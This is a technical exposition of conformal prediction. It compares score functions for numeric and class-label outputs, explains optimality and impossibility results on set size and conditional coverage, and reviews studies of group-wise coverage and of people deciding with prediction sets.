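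Coverage on the difficult MMLU-Pro benchmark, with the model running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. It averaged 63.9% across the other 11 combinations of calibration settings and was 50.8% for the worst of them. On the easier CommonsenseQA benchmark, the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%. On a third benchmark, which asks for the category of an encyclopedia entry, average coverage under mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another, so the same mismatch can lower or raise coverage.

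One possible cause of lower coverage is running the model at a lower temperature than the one used for calibration, though Doula and Mühlhäuser don't offer a theory of when coverage falls. Their score was 1 minus the probability of the answer. Suppose only two answers are plausible, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the true one a probability of 10%, for a score of 0.90. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 9 to 1 against to 81 to 1 against. The score rises to 0.988, so a threshold of, say, 0.92 from the higher temperature now excludes the true answer.

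Calibrating separately for each combination and using the largest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, but it produced larger sets. Pooling the calibration data from all combinations did not restore coverage, which was 68.6% on MMLU-Pro.

Further training has a similar effect, because it changes the score function. *Continual Calibration* (2026), a study of language models that learn a series of tasks, warns that coverage can collapse before accuracy does. Its strongest guarantees require a separate calibration set and threshold for each task. A change of model or settings is still easier to correct than a change of topic. The evaluator can run the new version on the old calibration questions and compute a new threshold without collecting new answers, as long as the further training did not include those questions.

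## Scores for numbers and class labels

Recalibration can restore coverage after the model or data changes, but it can't make the prediction sets informative. All scores fixed before calibration give the same coverage guarantee, so the choice between them depends on the size of their sets and how their misses are distributed between easy and hard cases.

### Uneven noise

Suppose half of all exam answers are short and half are long. The expert's marks follow a normal distribution centered on the model's prediction, with a standard deviation of 2 marks for short answers and 8 for long ones. The teacher wants 90% coverage and has so many calibration answers that chance hardly affects the threshold.

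The simplest score is the absolute residual from the earlier examples. Its formula and inverse image are

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|, C(x) = [f(x) − q, f(x) + q].

The interval's centre depends on the input, but its width is always 2q. Here q is 10.25, so every interval is 20.5 marks wide. These intervals cover nearly all short answers but only 80% of long ones.

The scaled residual divides the error by σ(x), an estimate of the typical error for inputs like x:

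s(x, y) = |y − f(x)|/σ(x), C(x) = [f(x) − qσ(x), f(x) + qσ(x)].

A second model, also fitted on the training set, supplies σ(x). *On Volume Minimization in Conformal Regression* (2025) traces this score to a 2008 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. If σ(x) is 2 for short answers and 8 for long ones, q is 1.645. The intervals are then 6.6 marks wide for short answers and 26.3 for long ones, with 90% coverage for both.

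Conformalized quantile regression, or CQR, doesn't need a central prediction. It estimates the 5% and 95% quantiles of the output for each input, lo(x) and hi(x), and uses the signed distance from y to the interval between them:

s(x, y) = max(lo(x) − y, y − hi(x)), C(x) = [lo(x) − q, hi(x) + q].

To learn the 95% quantile, the training procedure adds 0.95 to the loss for each unit by which an output exceeds its estimate and 0.05 for each unit by which an output falls short. The loss is smallest when 5% of outputs are above the estimate. The two ends of the interval can be at different distances from the median, so the interval can fit a skewed distribution.

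If the estimated quantiles are exact, q is 0 and CQR gives the same intervals as the scaled residual. Otherwise, CQR adds q marks to each end of every interval. Suppose the estimated quantiles are only 2.5 marks either side of the prediction for short answers and 10 for long ones, about a quarter too close in both cases. Calibration then adds 1.46 marks at each end, which is too much for short answers and too little for long ones. The scaled residual would completely correct a proportional error like this, because its threshold multiplies the width.

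The last score requires a model that predicts a whole probability density p(y | x):

s(x, y) = −log p(y | x), C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ e^(−q)}.

The set contains every output whose density is above a fixed level. For a normal curve, this is an interval centred on the prediction.

| Score | Width, short answers | Width, long answers | Average width | Coverage, short | Coverage, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
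| Absolute residual | 20.5 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 100% | 80% |
| Scaled residual | 6.6 | 26.3 | 16.4 | 90% | 90% |
| CQR, exact quantiles | 6.6 | 26.3 | 16.4 | 90% | 90% |
| CQR, quantiles too close | 7.9 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 95% | 85% |
| Negative log density | 8.6 | 22.0 | 15.3 | 97% | 83% |

The density score gives the smallest average width, and no other score can give a smaller one if the density is correct. It does this by missing more of the long answers, for which each extra percentage point of coverage adds more marks to the interval's width. The scaled residual is therefore the better choice here for a teacher who wants equal coverage for both kinds of answer, although its intervals are wider on average.

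### Interval widths in the 2019 experiments

*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced CQR and compared it with the two residual scores. On simulated data with uneven noise and some outliers, the average interval width at a 90% coverage target was 2.91 for the absolute residual, 2.86 for the scaled residual and 1.99 for CQR. All three had coverage between 91% and 92%.

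They then used 11 public datasets, on subjects such as medical spending, bicycle hire and concrete strength, with 20 random splits of each. They divided the outputs by their average size, so a width of 2 means twice that average.

| Method | Average width, random forests | Average width, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute residual | 2.24 | 2.16 |
| Scaled residual | 1.82 | 1.81 |
| CQR | 1.41 | 1.40 |
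| Quantile regression without calibration | 2.23 | 1.49 |

The conformal methods all had average coverage between 89.9% and 90.4%. Without calibration, coverage was 92.6% for the forests and 88.5% for the networks. CQR gave narrower intervals than both residual scores on ten of the 11 datasets.

Romano and colleagues attribute the weakness of the scaled residual to how σ(x) is usually fitted. A second model learns σ(x) from the first model's errors on the data the first model was trained on, and these are smaller than its errors on new data. A neural network that has nearly memorised its training data leaves almost no errors to learn from, so σ(x) is a poor guide to where new errors will be large. Adding a constant to σ(x) helped considerably in their experiments, but it also makes the interval widths more alike. If the noise level doesn't vary with x, estimating σ(x) only adds error, and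 the absolute residual tends to give narrower intervals.

Part of CQR's advantage came from tuning. With random forests, Romano and colleagues chose the quantile levels by cross-validation on the training data, and levels less extreme than 5% and 95% often worked better. This tuning doesn't affect the guarantee, because it doesn't use the calibration set.

Calibrating the two ends of the interval separately gives a stronger guarantee, that the output falls below the interval at most 5% of the time and above it at most 5% of the time. For neural networks, this raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58. The wider intervals could be worthwhile for someone for whom an overestimate is much worse than an underestimate.

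### Outputs with limits

Symmetric intervals fit badly when a prediction is near the end of the possible range. Suppose a very good answer has a predicted mark of 90 out of 100. The model's distribution for the mark, as a share of the maximum, is F(y) = y⁹, which has a standard deviation of about 9 marks and is heavily skewed, with most of its probability near the top. With a threshold of 1.645, the scaled residual gives a range from 75.1 to 104.9. The teacher can lower the upper end to 100 without losing coverage, but the lower end still doesn't account for the skew.

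Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2025), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, recommend the quantile residual for such outputs. It first finds F(y | x), the share of the predicted distribution at or below y, and then converts this to the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, whose distribution function is Φ:

s(x, y) = |Φ⁻¹(F(y | x))|, C(x) = [F⁻¹(Φ(−q) | x), F⁻¹(Φ(q) | x)].

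The interval can't go past the limits because F⁻¹ only returns possible outputs. For the good answer and the same threshold, the interval runs from 71.7 to 99.4. If the predicted distribution is normal, the quantile residual equals the scaled residual.

This score always cuts off both tails, but the distribution here is densest at the very top, so the interval leaves out the most likely marks. If the distribution is right, the range from 77.4 to 100 also has 90% coverage and is five marks narrower. The density score would produce a range like this.

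The evidence on width is mixed. Wu and colleagues simulated split-conformal prediction with beta regression, a standard model for proportions. Quantile residuals gave narrower intervals than scaled residuals with 50 observations but slightly wider ones with 500 or 1,000. They also predicted body fat from measurements such as waist and neck size in 183 young women, using 20 of them for testing. With the simpler of their two beta models, the split-conformal intervals were 13.2 percentage points wide for the scaled residual and 13.6 for the quantile residual. Both methods' intervals contained the true value for 19 of the 20 women. The quantile residual gave narrower intervals only with full conformal prediction, at 12.9 points against 13.0. Its main advantage is therefore that it respects the limits and the skew.

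### Calibrating the two ends in percentiles

The quantile residual ranks outputs by how far F(y | x) is from one half, so it gives the same sets as the score |F(y | x) − 0.5|. This works well if the model's errors are symmetric. If the model usually predicts too low, most true outputs fall in the upper part of their predicted distributions, and a symmetric interval that reaches high enough to cover them also extends further down than it needs to.

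Zou, Zhu and Nan (2026), in *Conformalized Percentile Interval*, instead take two separate order statistics of the calibration values F(y | x) and convert them back to outputs. They simulated a model whose F(y | x) values cluster near 1, using 200 calibration examples and a 90% target. With 5% assigned to each tail, the average interval spanned 0.62 of the percentile scale, compared with 0.93 for the symmetric score.

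However, the coverage in that simulation was only 89.1%. The published rule uses the 11th and 191st smallest values. Only 180 of the 201 equally likely gaps lie between them, so coverage is at most 89.6%. The proof includes one gap too many. Replacing the 11th smallest value with the 10th raises the figure to 181/201, just over 90%.

A second version has a more serious problem. It chooses the split between the tails separately for each input, to make the interval as short as possible. Zou and colleagues assume that the new output is equally likely to have any rank whatever its input is, but exchangeability implies this only on average over inputs. Suppose one tenth of cases always have the highest values of F(y | x) and another tenth always have the lowest. If the method cuts off the top tail for the first group and the bottom tail for the second, it misses every case in both groups, so coverage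 is 80%. The score |F(y | x) − c(x)|, where the training data determine the centre c(x), avoids this problem because the rank argument applies to it as usual.

### Sets in several pieces

All the scores for numbers except the density score give a single interval, or sometimes an empty set. This is a drawback when an output has two likely values. Suppose that, for the answer whose mark depends on whether the expert accepts an unusual reading of the question, the model predicts a density with two equal peaks, at 50 and 75, each with a standard deviation of 3 marks. A threshold of 4.06 for the density score admits every mark with a density of at least 0.017. The resulting set is 45.1 to 54.9 and 70.1 to 79.9, with a total width of 19.7 marks. The interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from 46.2 to 78.8, a width of 32.7 marks, and almost half of it is marks the expert is very unlikely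 to give.

*Prediction Sets and Conformal Inference with Interval Outcomes* makes the same argument against quantile methods when the smallest set consists of separate intervals. But a density is harder to estimate than two quantiles, and a false dip in the estimate leaves a gap in the set. The density score also depends on the scale of the output. Predicting the logarithm of a price instead of the price changes which values have the highest density, and so changes the set. The endpoints of a quantile interval convert directly from one scale to the other, except for the margin that CQR adds.

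### A comparison with newer models

In *TabReliBench*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained on many tables so that they can predict missing outputs in a new table without further training. Seven of the models also predict a whole distribution for each number. On 81 datasets, their uncalibrated 90% intervals had coverage close to 90%.

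The researchers then applied nine conformal methods, including split-conformal prediction with the absolute residual, the scaled residual, CQR's score and a score computed from F(y | x). CQR's score changed the seven models' interval widths only modestly, and it widened the intervals of two that had covered too little. It helped Bayesian additive regression trees, an older method, much more. That method's intervals had covered too much, and calibration made them considerably narrower, though still wider than those of all seven newer models.

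None of the nine methods reliably fixed uneven coverage. Zhao and colleagues looked for the slice of inputs with the worst coverage, then measured that slice's coverage on separate data. Calibration often lowered it, most of all for the regression trees, because narrowing intervals that are too wide on average also narrows those that were barely wide enough. In 2019, a better score could cut interval width by more than a third. With models that predict good distributions, the choice of model now seems to matter more than the choice of score. Calibration is still needed for the guarantee, since a model that had 90% coverage on these datasets may not have it on another.

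### Five scores for class labels

A classifier assigns a probability p(y) to each label y. The highest probability is p_max, and r(y) is the rank of label y, with rank 1 for the most probable label.

- The probability score is 1 − p(y). Its inverse image is every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.
- The margin score is the highest probability among the other labels minus p(y). If q is zero or more, the set contains every label whose probability is within q of the highest. If q is negative, it contains the top label when its lead is at least |q|, and is otherwise empty.
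- APS, short for adaptive prediction sets, adds up the probabilities of all labels more probable than y, then adds u·p(y). The number u is between 0 and 1, and in the original version it is random.
- RAPS, the regularized version, adds a penalty of λ for each rank beyond a chosen rank k, so unlikely labels get higher scores.
- SAPS uses only the highest probability and the ranks. The top label scores u·p_max, and every other label scores p_max + λ(r(y) − 2 + u).

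With fixed u, APS, RAPS and SAPS add labels in decreasing order of probability until the next label's score exceeds q. The table gives the scores of five labels, A to E, for two images. For the first image, the classifier's probabilities are 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02. For the second, they are 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18, so the prediction is very uncertain. APS, RAPS and SAPS use u = 1 here, with λ = 0.2 and k = 1.

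| Score | First image, A to E | Second image, A to E |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50, 0.70, 0.88, 0.94, 0.98 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 |
| Margin | −0.20, 0.20, 0.38, 0.44, 0.48 | −0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 |
| APS | 0.50, 0.80, 0.92, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.22, 0.43, 0.63, 0.82, 1.00 |
| RAPS | 0.50, 1.00, 1.32, 1.58, 1.80 | 0.22, 0.63, 1.03, 1.42, 1.80 |
| SAPS | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 1.10, 1.30 | 0.22, 0.42, 0.62, 0.82, 1.02 |

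With a threshold of 0.75, the probability score gives a set containing A and B for the first image and an empty set for the second. With a threshold of 0.95, APS gives three labels for the first image and four for the second. With a threshold of 0.25, the margin score gives two labels for the first image and all five for the second.

The probability score therefore gives its smallest set to the image whose predicted probabilities are spread most evenly across the labels. Coverage still holds, because the score leaves out labels where each one would add little probability. But a reader who takes a small set as a sign of confidence would be badly misled by an empty one. APS and the margin score are easier to interpret because they return larger sets for such images.

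### Does APS need randomization?

Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced APS in 2020 with a random u for each case. Boman reports and disputes their argument that exact coverage requires the random u.

The argument holds without calibration if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right. For the first image, A and B have a combined probability of 80%, and adding C raises it to 92%. No fixed set has exactly 90%. To average 90%, we draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and include C when 0.80 + 0.12u is at most 0.90, which happens five times out of six.

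Boman points out that calibration adjusts the threshold to the chosen u. Any fixed value gives the usual coverage if ties are rare. With u = 0, ties are common because every top label scores 0. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would then have 95% coverage even if the user asked for 90%. Boman therefore uses u = 0.001, which is enough to separate the top labels.

Replacing the random u with 0.001 also makes the sets smaller. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the average size fell from 20.9 to 15.5 labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photographs, and from 18.2 to 6.7 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The effect on RAPS was small, because its penalty already separates the top label from the rest.

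Boman is right about average coverage, but randomization has another benefit. If the probabilities are accurate, the randomized score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every image, so every image has the same coverage. For example, if one label has a probability of 99% and the threshold is 0.90, a random u gives a set that includes that label 91% of the time and is otherwise empty, so coverage is 90%. With u fixed at 0.001, the set always includes the label, so coverage is at least 99%, and harder images must have less than 90% to bring the average down. Few users would want an empty set when one label has a probability of 99%, so a small fixed u is usually the better choice. Someone who needs equal coverage for easy and hard images has a reason to keep the randomization.

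### Boman's benchmark

Average set size depends on the error rate, and a score can do well at 10% and badly at 1%. Boman therefore averages set size over 50 error rates, from 0.1% up to the classifier's own error rate, which is about 24% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The results are medians over 100 random splits into calibration and test images. ImageNet had 40,000 calibration images, and the two CIFAR datasets had 10,000 each. Each dataset had 10,000 test images.

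Several of the scores in the benchmark measure distances. The label distance compares the classifier's probabilities with a perfect prediction, which has 1 for the candidate label and 0 elsewhere. The mean distance compares the classifier's output for an image with its average output for calibration images of the candidate class. The fast-gradient score estimates how far the features, the numbers that enter the network's final layer, would have to move for the network to output the candidate label exactly. It divides the error in the output by the size of its gradient.

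| Score, with ResNet-50 | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 7.64 | 4.25 | 1.12 |
| Margin | 8.12 | 5.35 | 1.11 |
| Label distance | 8.46 | 5.57 | 1.14 |
| Mean distance | 8.53 | 2.78 | 1.08 |
| SAPS | 9.60 | 4.75 | 1.26 |
| RAPS | 9.92 | 4.92 | 1.35 |
| APS | 15.5 | 6.71 | 1.19 |

The margin result uses the network's logits, which are its raw outputs before conversion to probabilities, and measures distance by the angle between two lists of numbers. The previous table instead used the simple difference of probabilities, which gave an average of 166 labels on ImageNet. Unlike logits, this difference has an upper limit, because a label's margin can never exceed the top label's probability. Every image whose top probability is below the threshold therefore gets all 1,000 labels. This happens to many images at low error rates, where the threshold is close to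 1 because some calibration images have confident wrong predictions.

The ranking also depends on the network. Boman repeated the tests with ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT-B16. The mean distance did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, and the fast-gradient score did best only for the two ResNets on ImageNet. With ViT-B16 on ImageNet, prediction sets averaged 6.9 labels using the mean distance and 25.8 using APS.

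These results probably make the distance scores look better than they are. For most of them, Boman tried several distances and network layers and reported the best version in the main comparison, whereas RAPS and SAPS had a single setting of their penalties. The lowest error rates also strongly affect the average, because sets at those rates can contain hundreds of labels. The benchmark doesn't include the plain probability score, so users can't judge from it whether the more elaborate scores justify the extra work.

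Boman also tested giving each class its own threshold, after cutting ten of the CIFAR-100 classes to a tenth of their usual size and setting the error rate to 10%. Each rare class was the true label for about 0.1% of images, but on average it appeared in between 7% and 28% of the sets, depending on the score. With about ten calibration images for a class, the threshold is roughly the largest of their scores, so the label is included in many sets where it is wrong.

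### Scores that use calibration averages

The mean distance breaks the rule that the score function must be fixed before calibration. Boman leaves each calibration image out of its own class average to preserve exchangeability. Each calibration image is then compared with an average over the other n − 1 calibration images of its class, but the new image is compared with an average over all n. This breaks the symmetry that the rank argument needs, because every calibration image contributes to the new image's score and the new image contributes to none of the calibration scores.

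The exact guarantee fails in a small example. Suppose three images of one class have a single feature each, with values 0, 5 and 10, and arrive in random order. The first two form the calibration set, and the target error rate is one third, so the threshold is the larger of their two scores. If the new image has the value 10, each calibration image is 5 away from the other, and the threshold is 5. The new image is 7.5 away from their average of 2.5, so the set leaves out the true label. By symmetry, the same happens if the new image has the value 0. The set includes the true label only if the new image has the value 5, so coverage is one third instead of at least two thirds.

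The failure also occurs with other numbers. If the three values are independent draws from a normal distribution, coverage is about 55%, well below 67%. With many images per class, one image hardly changes the average, so coverage should be close to its target. Boman's ImageNet tests had about 40 calibration images per class, so the effect on those results was probably small, but the guarantee is only approximate.

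Computing the class averages on the training set, or on a separate part of the held-out data, restores the exact guarantee. Full conformal prediction also restores it, by adding the new image to the candidate class and comparing each of the n + 1 images with the average of the other n. This doesn't require refitting the network, because only the averages change.

### Aiming for a single label

Sometimes a set with one label allows an automatic decision, while any larger set goes to a person. A set of two is then almost as unhelpful as a set of five, so average size isn't what matters to the user. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2026) presents a score designed for this situation.

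For each input, they consider the set S that minimizes

(1 if S has more than one label, otherwise 0) + λ|S| − η × (total probability of S).

The first term is a fixed penalty for ambiguity, the second is a penalty for each label, and the third is a reward for the probability covered. As η increases, the best set only grows, adding the most probable labels first. A label's score is the value of η at which it enters the set. Calibration then chooses the threshold for η, so the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on accurate probabilities.

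With λ = 0.5, label A of the first image above enters the set when η passes 1.0. Labels B and C enter together at 4.76, D at 8.33 and E at 25. The set never has exactly two labels, because once the fixed charge applies, it is worth adding C as well as B. For the second image, A enters at 2.27 and the other four labels all enter at 3.85. A threshold of 3 therefore gives a single label for both images, while a threshold of 4 gives one label for the first and all five for the second.

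One can find these values without trying every η by plotting the total charge against the total probability for the top one, two, three and more labels. The scores are the slopes along the lower edge of these points, and the computing time grows linearly with the number of labels.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on image classification and on multiple-choice questions for language models. It produced more single-label sets than both the probability score and a cumulative score like APS, sometimes over 20% more, with little effect on average set size.

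Even when prediction sets contain the true label 90% of the time overall, those with only one label may be right less often. Suppose 70% of sets contain one label, and the larger sets always contain the true label. The single labels are then right only 86% of the time. A user who plans to act on single labels automatically should measure their accuracy separately.

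## The smallest valid sets and the limits on coverage for a given input

Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in practice, but the gains from a better score are limited. One score gives the smallest possible average set size, and no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input, for every distribution, without returning nearly useless sets.

### Set size as a testing error

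The expected set size is the number of outputs in the prediction set, or its length if the output is continuous, averaged over calibration sets and new inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues rewrite it as an error rate by treating the prediction set as a test of each candidate output. Rejecting the true output is a type I error, which has probability at most α, and accepting a false output is a type II error.

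To give the type II error a definite probability, imagine that someone replaces the true output with one drawn at random from all M possible outputs, ignoring the input. If Q is the resulting distribution of the data, then

E[size of C(X)] = M × P_Q(Y ∈ C(X)).

In the marking example, M is 101. A set from 62 to 82 contains 21 marks, so a randomly drawn mark falls in it with probability 21/101, or about 21%. Finding the smallest valid sets is therefore the same as finding the valid test that best detects random outputs.

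### Why the inverse density is the best score

Let p(y | x) be the true probability, or density, of output y given input x, and suppose the examples are independent draws. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the score 1/p(y | x) gives the smallest expected set size of any method whose coverage is at least 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution. The proof has five steps.

1. As in the proof of the universality theorem, fix an unordered collection of n + 1 examples. A valid method can reject in at most a share α of its orderings.
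2. Under exchangeability, each of the n + 1 examples is equally likely to come last.
3. Under Q, the last example has a random output. It contributes p(x)/M to the joint probability, while every other example contributes p(x)p(y | x). Putting a different example last only changes which factor p(y | x) is missing, so each example comes last with probability proportional to 1/p(y | x).
4. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in the theory of testing, the best test rejects the cases that are most probable under the alternative relative to the null hypothesis. Here it rejects a candidate whose 1/p(y | x) is among the largest of the n + 1 values, which is conformal prediction with that score.
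5. The same rule is best for every collection, so it is also best on average.

For example, suppose the expert would give one answer in the collection its mark with probability 5%, and another answer its mark with probability 1%. Under Q, the second answer is five times as likely as the first to be the one with the random mark.

The optimal method also uses randomness to reach its target coverage exactly. The teacher who asked for 92% coverage with 19 calibration answers got 95%. This method would, 60% of the time, leave out outputs whose scores fall between the 18th and 19th smallest calibration scores, which lowers coverage to 92%.

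In practice nobody knows p(y | x), so the smallest sets can only be approximated. An analyst who knew it could skip calibration and return the most probable outputs until their probabilities added up to 90%. Sets built from a score that uses an estimated density keep their coverage even if the estimate is bad, and are close to the smallest possible if it is good. The negative log density score is one way to do this, because taking the logarithm of 1/p(y | x) doesn't change the sets.

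As with the short and long answers, however, minimizing the average size makes coverage uneven. Tibshirani and colleagues simulated 500 examples in which the noise grew steadily with the input, and gave both the optimal score and the scaled residual the true mean and spread. The scaled-residual intervals were about 12.5% wider on average. With unlimited calibration data they would be about 7% wider, so part of the 12.5% was probably chance. The optimal intervals would then cover only 77% of outputs where the noise is greatest, while the scaled-residual intervals would cover 90% everywhere.

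### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

The scaled residual achieved even coverage in that simulation because it had the true spread. A user might want the same thing guaranteed without such knowledge:

P(Y ∈ C(x) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α for every possible input x and every distribution of independent examples.

The impossibility theorem applies to inputs that are not atoms. An atom is a value with a positive probability of occurring exactly, and a continuous measurement such as a pupil's writing time has none. At any non-atomic input, a method with this guarantee must return sets with an expected size of at least (1 − α)M. A rule that ignores the data can achieve this minimum by returning every possible output with probability 1 − α and the empty set otherwise. For exam marks at a 10% error rate, the sets would contain an average of at least 90.9 of the 101 marks. If the output can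 be any real number, the expected length is infinite.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, marks depend on writing time in some ordinary way. The second is identical, except that pupils who write for exactly 47.3 minutes get a mark drawn at random from 0 to 100. That exact time has probability zero, so the known examples almost surely contain no such pupil and have the same distribution in both cases. The guarantee must also hold in the second case, so the set for 47.3 minutes must contain a random mark at least 90% of the time, which means it must contain at least 90% of all marks on average. The method builds its sets from the known examples, so the set for 47.3 minutes must be just as large on average in the first case.

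For outputs on the real line, the random output can come from an interval of length L, so the expected length of the set must be at least 0.9L. Since L can be as large as we like, no finite length is enough.

Considering only atoms helps only if they are common. The exact text of an exam answer has a positive probability, but perhaps only one in a million. With 1,000 known examples, the chance that any of them has the same text is at most 0.1%. By the same argument, the average set must then contain at least 90.8 marks.

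Additional assumptions about the data can guarantee coverage at every input. For example, the textbook 90% prediction interval for linear regression has exactly 90% coverage at every input if the true relationship is linear and the noise is normal with constant spread. If those assumptions are wrong, coverage can fall below 90% at some or all inputs.

### The objection to average coverage

Coverage averaged over a population isn't enough for a patient who wants to know how reliable the prediction is for patients like them, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. If 5% of patients have a rare form of a disease, a method could miss every one of them and still reach 90% coverage overall by covering 94.7% of the others. The misses may also fall on the cases that matter most. In drug discovery, for example, sets with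 correct average coverage can understate the uncertainty about the most promising compounds (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023, *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*).

Defenders of conformal prediction usually reply that the impossibility theorem applies to every method. Anyone who promises 90% coverage for a particular patient is relying on an assumption about how similar patients vary, whereas average coverage holds even if that assumption is wrong. This is a good defence of the method, but the 90% is still not the probability that this patient's set is correct. A doctor can still ask how often the sets were correct for a recognisable group of similar patients, and how many patients that figure is based on.

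### Separate thresholds for groups and classes

The simplest way to guarantee coverage for chosen groups is to calibrate each group separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. The teacher would compute one threshold from the short calibration answers and another from the long ones. The rank argument applies within each group, so each has at least 90% coverage.

Setting a separate threshold for each group requires calibration data from every group. Suppose the error rate is 10% and 1,000 calibration examples divide evenly into ten groups. Each group's true coverage then varies across calibration samples with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 0.95 for a single threshold based on all the examples. The chance that at least one of the ten groups has true coverage below 85% is 43%. The number of groups also grows quickly when attributes combine. Ten yes-or-no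 attributes define 1,024 groups, which need at least 9,216 examples for finite thresholds at the same error rate.

Each class can also have its own threshold, computed from the calibration examples with that true label. A label enters the set if its score is at most the threshold for its class. This guarantees coverage for each true class, including rare ones. At a 10% error rate, any class with fewer than nine calibration examples appears in every set, so a problem with 1,000 classes needs at least 9,000 examples to avoid this.

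*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding compromise, which is to pool classes of similar difficulty into a few clusters and compute a threshold for each cluster. The guarantee then holds on average over each cluster, but not for each class in it.

A very low overall error rate keeps coverage high in every large group, without the user having to name the groups. Sets with 99.5% coverage miss at most 0.5% of all cases. Even if all the misses fall in a group that makes up 5% of cases, coverage in that group is still 90%. But 99.5% coverage requires at least 199 calibration examples, and it makes the sets larger for everyone.

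### Guarantees over a family of shifts

Separate calibration doesn't work when groups overlap, because a long answer by a younger pupil would belong to two groups with different thresholds. Gibbs and colleagues solve this with a different description of conditional coverage. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

E[f(X) × (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f, where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true output and 0 if it doesn't. A non-negative f amounts to a changed mix of inputs, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer. Guaranteeing coverage under every change of mix is impossible, but guaranteeing it for a chosen family F is not. If F contains only constant functions, the result is ordinary average coverage. If it contains an indicator for each group, the result is coverage for every group, whether or not the groups overlap.

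The threshold becomes a function g(x) from this family. For each candidate output, the method fits g to the calibration scores and the candidate's score, using the same kind of loss as quantile regression. The prediction set includes the candidate if the candidate's score is at most g(x).

Coverage in a group G is then at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most

(number of groups)/((n + 1) × P(X in G)).

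With 1,000 examples, 20 groups and a group that contains 5% of cases, the limit on how far the group's coverage can exceed 90% is 40 percentage points. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the group's coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. With 20,000 examples, the excess is at most two points. A randomized version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage with any amount of data.

The user has to choose the family of shifts in advance, and coverage isn't guaranteed under shifts outside it. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) lists this as a drawback. It also lists the larger sets, which that comparison attributes partly to the stronger guarantee. For families too rich for exact coverage, Gibbs and colleagues estimate how far coverage will be from its target under each shift.

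### Scores that approach conditional coverage

Conditional coverage can also improve as the model improves, without a guarantee for any particular sample size. If we knew how the scores were distributed at each input, we could use the 90% quantile of that distribution as the threshold there. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, divide the shortfall from this ideal into three parts:

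- error in estimating the score function
- random error in the threshold, because the calibration set is finite
- mismatch between the threshold and the quantile that this input needs.

When the noise is uneven, the absolute residual has a large mismatch that more calibration data would not reduce. The scaled residual and CQR reduce the mismatch with the same calibration data, but they need enough training data to learn the spread or the quantiles well.

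Localized methods keep the score unchanged and give more weight to calibration examples near the new input. Nearby examples quickly become scarce as the number of attributes grows. If three attributes are unrelated, keeping only the nearest tenth of examples on each leaves about ten out of 10,000, barely enough for a finite threshold at a 10% error rate. Min and colleagues show that centring the weights on the new input can break the average coverage guarantee, but that centring them on a random point drawn near that input preserves it.

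### Unequal coverage within groups

Two groups can have equal coverage overall but very different coverage in particular situations. In *Tilted Mondrian*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted occupations from biographies, with a 90% coverage target and separate thresholds for women and men. In the occupation with the largest gap, coverage for women and men still differed by 16.1 percentage points.

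Their remedy adjusts the scores before calibration. Within each occupation, it raises the scores of the gender with higher coverage and lowers those of the other, by amounts chosen on separate data. Calibrating women and men separately afterwards keeps the coverage guarantee for each group. The worst gap fell to 9.0 points, and the average set size changed by only about 0.01 labels. On two tasks with census data, the worst gaps fell from 3.7 to 1.4 points and from 3.3 to 2.4. On a fourth task, the gap rose from 1.0 to 1.3 points.

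Such adjustments can only redistribute coverage. If women's overall coverage stays fixed, raising it in one occupation requires lowering it in others. Suppose that occupation employs 10% of the women, and that women have higher coverage than men in occupations employing 50% of the women. Lowering women's coverage by one point in each of those occupations allows a five-point increase in the first. If men's coverage in the first occupation also falls by one point, the gap there closes by six points at most. Gao and colleagues prove that no method with the same restrictions can exceed this limit. A separate threshold for every combination of gender and occupation could close more of the gap, but only with enough calibration data for each combination.

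### People deciding with prediction sets

Many prediction sets go to a person who has to choose one answer. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested whether the sets help some groups more than others. They ran preregistered randomized trials with 600 people, who each answered 50 questions. The three tasks were to name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, infer an occupation from a biography, and recognise the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants saw no prediction set, some saw sets with a single threshold, and others saw sets with a separate threshold for each age group or gender. A fourth condition used a non-conformal method. The target coverage was 90%.

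The table gives the largest differences between groups. The last column compares how much the sets improved the odds of a correct answer. A ratio of 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task and thresholds | Coverage gap (points) | Set size gap (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, single | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photographs, by age group | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies, single | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
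| Biographies, by gender | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
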